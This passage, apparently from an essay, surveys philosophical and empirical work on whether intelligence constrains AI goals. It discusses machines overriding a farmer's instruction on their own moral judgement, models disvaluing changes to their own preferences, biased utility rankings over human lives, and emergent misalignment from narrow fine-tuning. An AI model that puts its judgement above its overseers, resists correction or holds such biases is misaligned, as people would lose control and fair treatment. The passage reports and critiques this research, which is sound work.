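He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute every part of it, and he doubts it is true. If Korsgaard is right that anyone who values their own ends is committed to valuing others, her argument might establish the first two parts. The third would still be uncertain, because people often fail to do what they think they ought to.

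Even if the Tall Order were true, it would not guarantee our safety. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace us with beings that get more pleasure from the same resources. Häggström also credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting a possibility between the two extremes, in which machines that revise their goals settle on one of a limited number of final goals. Designers would then have some choice, but not a free one.

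Häggström concludes that the risk remains because we cannot rule out either view. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly one in ten, but he bases that estimate on his other work, not on this argument.

### Making judgement part of intelligence

Some philosophers would rather change what engineers are trying to build. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of machines that pursue a fixed objective. King Midas chose such an objective badly when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that this would include his food. Since we are likely to make similar mistakes, Russell wants machines to pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are. Such a machine has a reason to ask us before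 it acts and to let us switch it off.

Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but does not go far enough, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. Wright and Sparks want machines to judge for themselves which ends are good. They think a machine that pursues pointless ends very efficiently is not really intelligent.

This proposal changes little if it is only about how to use the word. Aristotle refused to call a clever bad man wise, but that did not make the man less dangerous. The proposal is more interesting as a way to design machines, but it needs some way to check the machine's judgement. A farmer might tell his machine to drain a pond, and the machine might conclude that the newts in it matter more than another acre of barley. If the machine is wrong, the farmer will want it to give way. Wright and Sparks reply that a machine which responds to reasons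 would know that it could be mistaken and would consult him. But it would treat his view as advice, whereas Russell's machine tries to find out what he wants.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) suggests that language models have already acquired many human values, because they learn from text that people wrote and absorb people's values along with their knowledge. Heylighen thinks they need those values to be intelligent at all, since any action has an enormous number of possible consequences and a mind with no sense of what matters would never finish considering them. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

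A travel agent needs some idea of what travellers care about so that she can ignore the irrelevant effects of a booking, but a burglar also needs to know what householders value so that he can choose what to steal. A model trained on many kinds of writing has learned what many different people want, but this does not determine whose wants it will serve. Heylighen himself says that a language model's goals come from its users' prompts, and a user may want to harm someone. He also says that developers still have to ensure that models apply the ethical values they have learned, which suggests that learning them is not enough.

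### Kayaks and asteroids

Researchers can also examine which goals present training produces. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They had a model choose between two outcomes at a time by replying only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They counted a model as preferring the outcome it picked more often.

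They tested 23 models and fitted a utility function to each one's choices. Because the choices varied, they gave every outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², instead of a single number. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

*P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))*

where *Φ* gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If *x* has a mean of 2, *y* has a mean of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the result is *Φ*(1), so the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

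The more capable models' choices fitted such a function better, and their preferences less often formed a circle like that of the woman with the bicycles. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of outcomes would make a quarter of all sets of three circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. The more capable models also valued gambles at closer to their expected utility.

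Mazeika and colleagues then asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the fitted utilities do not explain the other answers, which make up almost 40 per cent.

Some of the experiment's results are a reason to question how stable the preferences are. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose, and point out that averaging over both orders of the options makes the utility functions fit better. But averaging would improve the fit even if the habit had nothing to do with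 indifference, because it cancels any bias towards one answer. The habit was rarer in larger models, so it is a more serious worry for the smaller ones.

GPT-4o and its smaller version did still give similar rankings when the questions were in any of seven languages, contained typing errors, used different labels for the options or appeared in the middle of long software logs. None of these changes is quite like the switch from lives saved to deaths in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The models were also only answering questions, and their choices had no practical consequences for them.

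Preferences can be coherent without being good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. It could be perfectly consistent about this, as the physician's opposite was.

More capable models also had more similar preferences. We would expect this if intelligence constrained goals, since better reasoners would tend to reach the same conclusions. But the models had also learned from much of the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues favour that explanation. Their developers had also trained them for similar work as chat assistants. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different writing and see whether their preferences still converged. Even if they did, this would not show that a capable mind with other preferences is impossible,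 because all the models would have learned from human writing.

In another result, which resembles Häggström's paperclip machine, the more capable models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not mean the models actively resist such changes, and another of their experiments suggests that changing a model's preferences is not difficult. They used a language model to simulate small panels of American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 of the panels' choices. On new questions, its agreement with the panels' majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Before training, it named its highest-utility option in 36.6 per cent of open questions. After training, it named the highest-utility option under its new preferences in 30.0 per cent. This is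 modest evidence for separation in practice, since the model's preferences changed much more than its tendency to act on them.

### Narrow lessons and broad changes

In that experiment the researchers changed the preferences they meant to change, but other training has had much wider effects than its subject would suggest. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on computer code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which summarises the research, this can make a model give answers at odds with human interests to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary failure of a model's safeguards because the model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

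Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A single rank-1 adapter was enough. It alters a table of numbers inside the model by adding one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that means choosing 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to remove most of what a model knows, so models with similar abilities can probably have quite different values. A direct test would also have to measure those abilities.

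The same experiments suggest that trainers cannot set each value separately. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why some questions bring out more misalignment than others. They found that the model's internal activity while it read a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be after the training. The narrow training therefore seems to work on tendencies that the model already has. They also found that the internal changes on the training questions overlapped considerably with those on the unrelated test questions.

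They tried to avoid the broad change by varying the training schedule. No schedule clearly produced a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied a penalty for moving the model's answers too far from the original ones during training. If the penalty works, a model can combine the bad habit with otherwise decent values, but ordinary training does not produce that combination. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with both findings, because he claimed only that such combinations are possible.

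Heylighen's idea that models absorb values from human writing may help explain why the values change together. In that writing, someone who recommends a dangerous treatment is often callous or dishonest in other ways. The easiest way for a model to learn to give bad medical advice may be to write more like that sort of person, whatever the subject.
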